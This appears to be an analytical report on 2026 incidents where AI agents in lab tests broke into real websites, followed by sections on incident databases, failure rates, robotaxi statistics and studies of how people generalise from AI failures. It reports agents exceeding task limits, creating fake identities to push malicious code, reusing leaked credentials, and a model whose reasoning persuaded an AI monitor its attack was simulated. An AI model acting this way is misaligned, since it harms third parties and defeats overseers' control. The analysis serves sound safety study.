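Irregular, the contractor, maintains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the later disclosures "refer to the same underlying issue" as Anthropic's. Irregular had invented a company for a test about a dishonest employee, and the name matched a real website. Because the test environment had an open internet connection, a few models targeted the real site. Constantin (2026) concludes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that what looked like four labs losing control of four models was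 mostly one supplier's problem.

This is a good reason not to count four separate failures, but it does not excuse the labs. All four trusted the same supplier, and none caught its mistake. Anthropic admits that it could have checked the connections before testing and monitored the logs during the tests. Sabin's source said that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

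Irregular's explanation of one unlucky company name also cannot account for all of Anthropic's cases, because the three that Anthropic reported in July came from three different fictional scenarios. All three involved the open connection, which went unnoticed from at least January until July.

An open connection also didn't usually lead to a break-in. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It argues that they reveal nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so badly protected that most frontier models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about the models' skill, but it doesn't address their restraint. The same mistake gave both Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini an opportunity to break in. When there were signs that the target was real, Claude carried on in all four of its runs, while Google says that Gemini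 stopped each time.

### The cases without the contractor

Irregular had no part in the Hugging Face break-in or in the AISI case. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools. In the most serious sequence, an agent created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

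AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its totals imply the following rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI ran all seven models on the same two simulated networks, so the gap is evidence that the models differ. Mythos 5 was also the model in the Irregular incident that worried Anthropic most, in which it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Because the fault appeared in the same model under two testing organizations, it is unlikely to lie only in the tests.

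The runs were not fully separate, however. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. In one case, the trouble spread directly from one company's model to another's. OpenAI (2026) says in its August statement on outside tests that its model reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public.

The lack of incidents among the other five models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if each of their 44 runs had carried the same 1-in-35 risk as GPT-5.6 Sol's, there would have been about a 28% chance of no incidents. Some of those models may have lacked the skill to cause one.

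### Rival explanations

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now a researcher at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, blames OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices". She says presenting its models as autonomous is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

OpenAI's own findings support much of her criticism. These tests lacked the monitoring the company used elsewhere. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later test, the usual ChatGPT set-up and instructions reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials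 from its security monitoring tool.

Even if Khlaaf is right that careless engineering at OpenAI was the cause, the lesson extends well beyond OpenAI. AISI says that testing with internet access on and safety filters off was common practice, and that AISI itself was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cites Meta's case alongside its competitors' as evidence of the risks of using unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

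WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, also blames people, but for failing to control the agents. Its account, based on a talk by OpenAI's team at the Black Hat security conference, begins with someone forgetting to supply a file the agents needed. Nobody had fully set out which methods were acceptable, and the events unfolded over weeks, so there was time to intervene. Staff at any lab could forget a file or leave instructions vague, so this explanation gives other companies more reason than Khlaaf's does to check their own tests.

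In *Going rogue*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström draws the widest lesson. He calls the Hugging Face break-in the clearest warning so far that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous abilities. He is answering the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, who objected to the word "rogue", arguing that the models had no agenda. In Buckley's view, people built a test that rewarded success, relaxed the controls and underestimated the models.

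Häggström accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts but is not reassured by them. He cites a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and pursues that goal so relentlessly that it causes a catastrophe. That AI would not be rogue in Buckley's sense either. If Häggström is right, the danger comes from combining ability with single-minded pursuit of an assigned goal, and any company's agents could have both.

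He also rejects the suggestion that OpenAI staged the break-in for publicity. Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack before OpenAI came forward, which supports his view.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says the risks need the whole industry's attention. A company with an embarrassing failure has an interest in presenting it as an industry-wide problem. Google's account is convenient for Google in a different way. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), the company called its case "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment and said the model had acted appropriately by stopping.

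### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's explanation deserves more weight because the company revised it to be less favourable to itself. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they kept treating real systems as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

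Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from chosen points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same computer outputs one at a time, without the earlier part of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognize that a system was real, which suggests that working on the task had distorted the model's reading of the evidence.

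The reruns also weakened a more hopeful finding from July, when Anthropic noted that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped once it recognized that its target was real. When researchers reran that model, it continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. The same doubt applies to Google's defence of Gemini, because a model that stops only half the time would still stop in all of three cases about one time in eight.

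Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before acting, the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far the 30% applies to real systems. In their replay, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar conduct in OpenAI's models, so recklessness in pursuit of a task is probably not confined to Anthropic's models.

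Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet. But it found in September that good containment would also have hidden a fault in the models, which could then have appeared somewhere with weaker barriers.

### Agents with no way to finish

The agents in several of these cases were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that they could not finish without going beyond the task's limits. Two of Anthropic's three July incidents began when Claude had trouble reaching its intended target.

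Impossible tasks are a plausible common cause of the incidents, but not a full explanation. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack. The explanation involves both the models and the tests, because training that rewards persistence can produce an agent that does not give up, and a broken test gives that agent a reason to look elsewhere for a solution. Fixing the test would remove the immediate problem, but customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible.

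OpenAI now says it is training models to recognize broken tasks and stop safely. Anthropic has added a test in which the only solution lies outside the permitted limits. Other labs could learn from both changes whether or not they used Irregular.

### What a count of four labs can show

Suppose there are five frontier labs, and four of them have a break-in of this kind within a year. If each lab has the same probability p of having one, and the failures are otherwise independent, then:

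Chance of exactly four in five = 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p)

This makes it possible to compare a fault that all five labs share with separate failures that happen to occur in the same year:

| Explanation | Chance for each lab | Chance of exactly four in five |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fault | 50% | 15.6% |
| Separate failures, each rare | 2% | 0.00008% |
| Separate failures, each fairly common | 20% | 0.64% |

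The count is about 200,000 times as likely under a shared fault as under rare separate failures, but only about 24 times as likely as under fairly common ones. Someone who began with a 10% probability of a shared fault would end up almost certain of it in the first comparison, but at about 73% in the second. With the plumbers' starting probability of 0.1%, the results would be 99.5% and 2.4%.

The 2% figure may be too low for companies that test so much, because a rare event becomes likely over enough runs. In Anthropic's first review, about 1 run in 23,500 led to a break-in. If runs were independent, a lab with that rate would have a 20% chance of at least one break-in after about 5,200 runs and a 50% chance after about 16,300. The rate comes from tests with the open connection, so it does not measure how often a lab would fail without that mistake.

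If every lab had an 80% chance of a break-in each year, the count would favour separate failures by about 2.6 to 1. Outsiders would still have good reason to worry about the industry, because most labs could expect a break-in every year, even if each failed for its own reasons.

The calculation also does not show where the shared fault lies. A misconfigured test that gave each lab a 50% chance of an incident would produce the same ratios as a reckless habit that all the models had learned. In most of the 2026 cases, investigators found the contractor's open connection, so they did not need to infer a shared cause from the count.

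Without the contractor's tests, only two of the five labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have a case. That count favours a shared fault over independent incidents by about 83 to 1 if each lab had a 2% chance of an incident, but by only 1.5 to 1 if each had a 20% chance. The count alone is therefore weak evidence of a further fault in the models unless such incidents are rare. The reruns and the stuck agents are better evidence because they concern how the failures happened.

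### Searching the records

A company that calls an incident isolated is predicting that its other records contain nothing similar. A look-back review tests that prediction by searching past records for failures like the one that has just come to light. Finding more cases counts against the claim, and a thorough search that finds none supports it.

Anthropic's review shows why waiting for complaints is a poor way to find break-ins. Two of the three organizations in its July report had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. The lack of complaints before July was therefore almost no evidence of safety. Chicago's health board likewise learned of many dysentery cases only by writing to former hotel guests.

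The first search relied on AI agents to look through the records, and it missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained the January incident, in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

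That result is evidence that such break-ins were rare in Anthropic's records, but it has limits. A search that caught only 80% of cases would still find all four known ones about 41% of the time. The search also looked for signs of internet access, so it could not uncover misconduct without them, such as tampering inside a company's own network. And Anthropic used its own model to judge the conduct of its other models. In a separate trial, Mythos 5's written reasoning persuaded one type of AI monitor that the model's attack was only simulated. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents for an independent investigation, which could test some of these weaknesses.

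OpenAI's search also found more cases. In a July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it had found nothing else as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face break-in. AISI is also auditing its past tests.

The announcements in July and August came close together partly because one discovery led to the next, although the incidents had begun in January. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search, and that search led to the discovery of the fault in Irregular's tests and to warnings to other labs.

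A review helps outsiders only if the company publishes what it finds. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of its incidents at the end of July but thought they did not require public disclosure. In early September, the public count was therefore three labs in five. If separate failures had a 20% chance of occurring at each lab, that count favours a shared fault over separate failures by only about 6 to 1, a quarter of the ratio after Google confirmed its case.

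## What can counts of AI incidents show?

For about seven weeks in 2026, the public count of labs with a break-in was too low because Google had not disclosed its cases. Public lists of AI incidents also miss undisclosed cases, on a larger scale. And they lack a figure for exposure, the amount of use in which the failures occurred.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Suppose one chatbot has 10 known incidents in a billion conversations and another has 2 in 10 million. The first has five times as many incidents, but the second fails 20 times as often. Trends in counts can mislead in the same way. If incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third.

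### How two lists collect their cases

A non-profit group runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document, and editors group the documents into numbered incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to include an event if it allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. In mid-November 2026 the newest incident was number 1828, but the true total is a little different because editors sometimes merge or retire numbers.

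The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm), or neither. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, nearly 11 times as many as the other database.

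Much of that gap comes from what each list counts. The OECD's entries for the first days of December include a warning about AI from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a cryptocurrency exchange's new fund for encryption research. The same fall in the price of Bitcoin has two separate entries. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can count several times. The OECD doesn't verify the news reports. Its description of the method puts the daily number of incidents and hazards at around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

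The OECD monitor's sorting can also depart from the OECD's own definitions, under which an incident requires actual harm. The monitor labelled one case an incident even though bank staff and police in Taiwan had stopped an 81-year-old man from paying a scammer who had sent him AI-generated pictures.

The AI Incident Database avoids some of this double counting because its editors add later articles and lawsuits about an incident to its existing entry. But the incidents vary widely in size. One covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Two others each cover a Florida household that received fake pictures of its missing dog. The editors may also list a campaign as one incident and a notable event within it as another.

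Many of the entries record people misusing AI rather than AI failing. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July into themes. Scams, political influence operations and synthetic sexual abuse made up 64 of them, and in most of these cases people used AI to deceive or abuse others. These harms are serious, but the software may have worked as its makers intended.

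Two lists of incidents can draw on the same evidence. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so a rise in the tracker would not independently confirm a rise in the database.

### Which failures reach a list

The database added 109 incidents between February and April, as Atherton reported in an earlier roundup, and 148 in the next three months, an increase of more than a third. Part of the increase reflects where the editors looked. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and searched older local press coverage for more. Kosovo's high count is mainly a result of that search, not evidence that the country has an unusually large problem with AI.

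Searches like this also turn up old cases. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the figures for past years keep changing for this reason, which makes the most recent year hard to compare with earlier ones.

News coverage can make rare failures look common. Newspapers report when a robotaxi hits a child, but not when a million other trips end normally. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) recall that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and end the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise, although such crashes may not be typical of these vehicles.

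Undisclosed failures cause the opposite error. The earliest of the 2026 lab break-ins happened in January, but nobody could have added it to a public list before the labs began searching their records in July. Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of recorded incidents in a country or sector is not evidence that none occurred, and that harms inside private organizations are probably underrepresented.

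The editors normally and deliberately leave out errors that stay inside a test, and dangerous behaviour that a built-in safeguard stops. That is sensible for a record of harm, but it removes evidence about the models. For instance, better containment would have kept Anthropic's break-ins off the list.

Even a published case may not identify the developer whose product failed. In number 1828, agents tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organization, during tests by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs in late October. Trajectory identified the agents as publicly available frontier models, but Epoch did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which ones were involved. Anyone counting incidents by developer would have to leave this one out or guess.

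### The penalty for looking

A company's public incident count depends on how often its systems fail and on what share of those failures it finds and publishes. Suppose one company has 50 incidents in a year, searches hard for them and publishes 80%. Another has 200, rarely looks for them and publishes 5%. The public sees 40 incidents at the first company and 10 at the second, so the first appears four times as bad even though it had a quarter as many incidents.

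This gives companies a reason not to search, or to search and keep quiet. It also makes the plumbing analogy more persuasive than it should be, because a company that discloses nothing can describe the one failure that becomes public anyway as isolated. The penalty would be smaller if readers asked each company how many records it had searched as well as how many incidents it had found. Anthropic published both numbers for its first review, so outsiders could calculate a rate for those tests.

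Lists of incidents can still settle some arguments without a rate. One well-documented case refutes the claim that something has never happened. Atherton and McGregor use the term "variant" for a separate event involving the same system, with similar causes and harms. Several variants are good evidence that the first event wasn't a fluke, even if nobody knows how often the system was used.

### Driverless cars, where one company publishes its miles

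Road safety researchers have long divided crashes by miles driven, and Waymo, a driverless car company, publishes the figures needed to do this. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer such crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its rate of crashes with a serious injury or death was 95% lower.

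The human figure is partly an estimate. Waymo adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 crash records that driverless car companies had filed with the government, which described only 977 separate incidents. General Motors, for example, had filed its own report of each incident involving Cruise, which it owned. The researchers then removed cases such as crashes on private property or with a person driving, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only about 22%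 of those to the police.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 68% below that of human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure, which came from a different method. Both studies rely on Waymo's mileage data, so neither can be used to check it.

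The same study shows how misleading a plain count would have been. With supervised driving included, Waymo had 89 police-reportable crashes, Cruise had 50, Zoox had 10 and all other companies had 10 combined. That count makes Waymo look worst, but nobody outside the other companies can tell whether it was, because they did not publish how many miles they drove.

Waymo's record is therefore good evidence about Waymo but almost no evidence about its competitors. One company's record, good or bad, doesn't show how safe driverless cars are in general. Defenders of the technology can fairly say that at least one company has made it work better than human drivers on city streets. To say the same of another company, they would need data from that company's driving or a reason to think its cars share whatever makes Waymo's safe.

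The average also obscures differences between cities and software versions. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though based on few miles. The software also changes, as the automated-driving researcher Bryan Reimer notes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Part of the record therefore comes from versions no longer on the road.

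A fleet can also have a low crash rate while every car shares the same fault. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure. In a separate incident, a Waymo had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Sataua quotes the company as saying that there were no injuries or collisions. These events therefore added nothing to the crash count, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets anyway. The regulator was judging what the cars might do next time, which it could not learn from the mileage figures.

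### What a clean record proves

Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for systems that have not failed yet. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

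After 1,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. We would need about 30,000 such runs to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The rule also works for miles. Waymo recorded no serious-injury crashes in three of its areas, but the three clean records are not equally impressive:

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
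|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the record shows that the cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers are. The evidence from Austin is just strong enough to show the same. The cars have had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but that isn't enough to show a difference, because average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without one. Atlanta's record is encouraging mainly because of the evidence from the other cities.

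All this assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue of software. Suppose hospitals use ten AI products, each installed at 100 sites, and a fault in a product would show up at all 100 or at none. A year without failures at the 1,000 sites sounds like 1,000 clean trials but is really ten. The rule of three is slightly rough for such small numbers, so it is better to solve the equation exactly:

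(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 26%

The ceiling is then about 26% instead of 0.3%, for the same reason that a year without incidents proved little about the robotaxis in a city with power cuts. A company that advertises a thousand trouble-free customers may have shown little if they all use the product the same way. Waymo's miles are not fully independent either, because its cars share software, so the ceilings in the table are probably somewhat too low. But crashes also depend heavily on other road users and local conditions, which vary from mile to mile.

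For AI agents, it is not obvious what to count as a trial. A request to summarize an email and a week of unsupervised work on a company's servers could each count as one task. The incident rate per task would then fall whenever customers sent more easy requests, even if the dangerous work became no safer. A useful figure would separate tasks by how much access the agent had and how long it ran unsupervised, much as road researchers separate freeways from city streets.

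### What the law requires companies to report

Several incident reporting requirements are in force at the end of 2026. Since 2021, the US federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not the number of miles driven. The IIHS could therefore calculate a crash rate for only one company, and its researchers concluded that the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

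Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count,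 but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Break-ins like those of 2026, which injured nobody, could easily fall outside the law. New York has passed a similar law that is due to take effect in January 2027.

These laws should bring more incidents to officials' attention, but they will not provide failure rates, because none of them makes AI companies publish how many tasks their models carry out. The public may not see individual incident reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymized summaries.

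Mandatory reporting could reduce the disadvantage of reporting incidents honestly, since a company's competitors would have to report too. But California counts its reporting deadline from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records may have nothing to report.

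## Do people generalise too readily from one AI failure?

Most people never see a failure rate for AI. They hear about one system that went wrong and judge the others by it. Experiments on spillover, in which a judgement about one member of a group spreads to the rest, find that people often generalise more from an AI's failure than from a person's, but it is harder to show that they are wrong to do so.

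### A saboteur in the office

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, ran two online experiments with American adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant that does calculations and looks up information, described to some as a chatbot and to others as a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment on the day of an important deadline, to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its colleagues' work, and many of them were scolded. In a neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure.

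Participants then rated both the assistant and its group (chatbot assistants or human assistants) from 1 to 7. The main score was the average of six ratings of how likely each was to behave immorally, for example by doing something illegal against orders. Participants also rated how likely each was to behave well and how much moral concern it deserved.

The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but named the assistant Ezal, a name that volunteers in a pilot study had found neither strongly human nor strongly machine-like. Everyone now rated two much wider groups, AIs in general and humans in general. These are the average scores for immoral behaviour, with each group rated by people who had read about one of its members:

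| Group | After the neutral story | After the sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both groups. It explained about 13% of the variation in scores that the other factors did not account for (partial eta squared = 0.13). The effects on expected good behaviour (0.06) and moral concern (0.02) were smaller. Chatbots lost somewhat more standing than human assistants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

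In the second experiment, the sabotage affected participants' views of AIs in general but had no detectable effect on their views of humans in general. The effect size for this difference was fairly small (0.04).

Participants judged the human Ezal about as harshly as the AI Ezal. His own score rose by 2.88 points, and the AI's rose by 2.79. But the score for AIs in general rose about 39% as much as the AI Ezal's, while the score for humans in general rose about 3% as much as the human Ezal's. In the first experiment, the corresponding figures were 63% and 31%. Manoli and colleagues write that the chatbot's own score rose more than the human assistant's in that experiment, but their averages show the reverse.

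The "double standard" in the title refers to how far opinions moved. Even after reading about the sabotage, people rated AIs in general as less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Their opinion of humans was already fairly low, and reading about a human saboteur did not lower it further.

The second experiment also gave the assistant a name, widened the groups and asked everyone to rate both, and any of these changes could have protected humans in general from spillover. The story is also odd for an AI, because wanting an excuse for late work is a very human motive. In each study, the researchers excluded roughly 18% of recruits, many of whom had failed a check on what they had read, such as whether the assistant was a human or an AI.

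### Benefit errors in one state and the next

People also generalize from ordinary mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people, mostly about errors in government services. One used a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after an algorithm recalculated it. Some participants read a version that blamed a person instead. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong.

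People generalised more from the algorithm's failure than from the person's, with average ratings of 5.32 and 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was 0.36 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Similar stories produced gaps of 0.35 in a nationally representative sample and 0.34 among people who worked or had trained in technology. In another experiment, 502 people took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who knew more generalised just as much as those who knew less.

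Longoni and colleagues argue that the gap arises because people think algorithms are more alike than people are. Participants did rate algorithms as more alike (5.60 versus 4.46 on a 7-point scale), and this belief statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. But they gave these ratings after predicting the second failure, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

A further experiment is better evidence, because it directly changed what participants believed about how similar the algorithms were. Some read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Their average for the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 among those who did not read this, and was no longer reliably different from the average for a person. If participants had distrusted algorithms in general, the note should have made little difference. The note was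 heavy-handed, though, and some participants may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Longoni and colleagues suggest that people no longer saw such a system as an outsider. A simpler explanation is that a person who checks the calculations might catch some errors. The gap was clear only among people who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 for discomfort with new technology.

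People who generalise from one AI failure can lose money as a result. In one experiment, parents and expectant parents read about errors in a family benefit programme in Michigan. They were less willing to apply for the same benefit in their own state if an algorithm, rather than a person, had made the errors. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, they averaged 3.97 when an algorithm was at fault and 2.93 when a person was. The situation was hypothetical, but a family that really didn't apply would lose money even if its own state's system worked well.

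Participants in these experiments expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person. But because every participant read about a failure, the experiments don't show how much the first failure changed either expectation.

### When a larger reaction is reasonable

The news stories about government errors did not tell readers how alike the systems were, so readers had to guess. If AI systems do fail together more often than people do, it is reasonable to generalise more from one AI's failure than from one person's. Language models from different companies share many of their wrong answers, and in one comparison they overlapped more than human annotators did. However, this does not mean that two states' benefit calculators share faults.

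Longoni and colleagues think different agencies' AI systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies either hire various contractors or build their own. This is a good reason to expect different software, but one contractor may sell to several states, and separately written programs can still contain the same mistake. In their subtitle, the researchers claim that people overgeneralize. Whether people do depends on how often the real systems fail together, which the experiments did not measure.

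People might also react more strongly to an AI's misdeed because they have less experience of AI. Suppose someone knows of 10 AI assistants and 1,000 human assistants, and 20% of each group have behaved badly. Learning of one more badly behaved assistant in each group would raise their estimate of the rate to 27% for AI (3 out of 11) but only to 20.1% for humans (201 out of 1,001). This person applies the same rule to both groups and need not think that AIs are more alike than humans are. Manoli and colleagues also suggest that people may not have enough experience of AI to hold settled views about its morals.

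Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of experiments that found a clearer mistake. People assumed that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. When an AI failed at something humans find easy, they underestimated how well it would do on other tasks, even though an AI that fails an easy task may still perform well overall. They also read too much into its successes on tasks that humans find hard. The experiments were about judgements of a single AI, but someone who underrates one system in this way could easily go on to underrate others.

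### Accidents as signals

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that the public reaction to an accident depends partly on what people think it signals. A train crash can kill many people with little effect on public opinion of trains, because the risks are familiar. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country if people take it as a warning of worse to come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, sets out to explain why events that experts consider minor can have large social and economic effects.

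An expert who counts deaths is measuring the harm an accident did, while an alarmed member of the public may be asking what the accident reveals about the next one. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, but it was still reasonable to ask what the same kind of agent might do with access to something more dangerous.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it frightened people about nuclear power in general. Woods, Dekker and colleagues (2010) argue in *Behind Human Error* that the accident exposed a general problem. Emergency planners had prepared for large equipment failures, not for a series of small faults combined with operators misjudging the situation. Any plant with similar plans had the same gap. People who took the accident as evidence about other reactors were therefore partly right, although few could have known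 why.

Woods and colleagues borrow a story from the researcher Zvi Lanir to explain how an industry can miss such a lesson. A Mr Webster comes home early and finds his wife with their servant. She is surprised because she did not know when he would be back, but he is astonished because he was wrong about his whole marriage. He can avoid rethinking the marriage by blaming only the servant.

In their view, the American nuclear industry eventually did much the same. Early investigations looked at how people and machines worked together, but the industry later turned to local, technical repairs. New sensors and clearer instructions made plants safer, yet similar problems recurred, including in an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

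In 2008 the management researchers Michael Barnett and Andrew King reported that an accident at one American chemical company could also lower the share prices of others. The effect weakened after the industry set up Responsible Care, a joint safety and environmental programme.

Investors have a financial reason to judge this carefully, but other companies' share prices may fall because investors expect the accident to bring stricter rules for everyone, rather than because they think those companies' plants are unsafe. Weaker spillover doesn't prove that the plants became safer, either. In an earlier study, King and Michael Lenox found no evidence that companies in Responsible Care improved their environmental performance faster than those outside it. An AI industry body might likewise calm investors without making any model safer.

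### "It couldn't happen here"

People in an organization often make the opposite mistake and learn too little from accidents elsewhere. Richard Cook and David Woods named this habit "distancing through differencing" in a 2006 book chapter about a chemical fire, and Woods and colleagues retell the case in detail.

The fire broke out during maintenance on a machine in an American factory that made high-technology products. Safety systems put it out and nobody was hurt, but it may have cost the company more than a million dollars. Earlier that year, the company had had a very similar fire at a plant in another country.

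The American staff had known about the first fire almost as soon as it happened. They noted that the other plant was abroad, had a slightly different model of the machine and used different systems to contain fires. They decided the incident "couldn't happen here" and did not look for similar hazards in their own plant. Local workers thought their foreign colleagues were less skilled and less careful.

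After the second fire, people at the American plant reasoned about one another in the same way. Workers on a different shift in the same area blamed the fire on the poorer skills of the shift on duty. There was no evidence for this, and one of the workers involved was among the more skilled.

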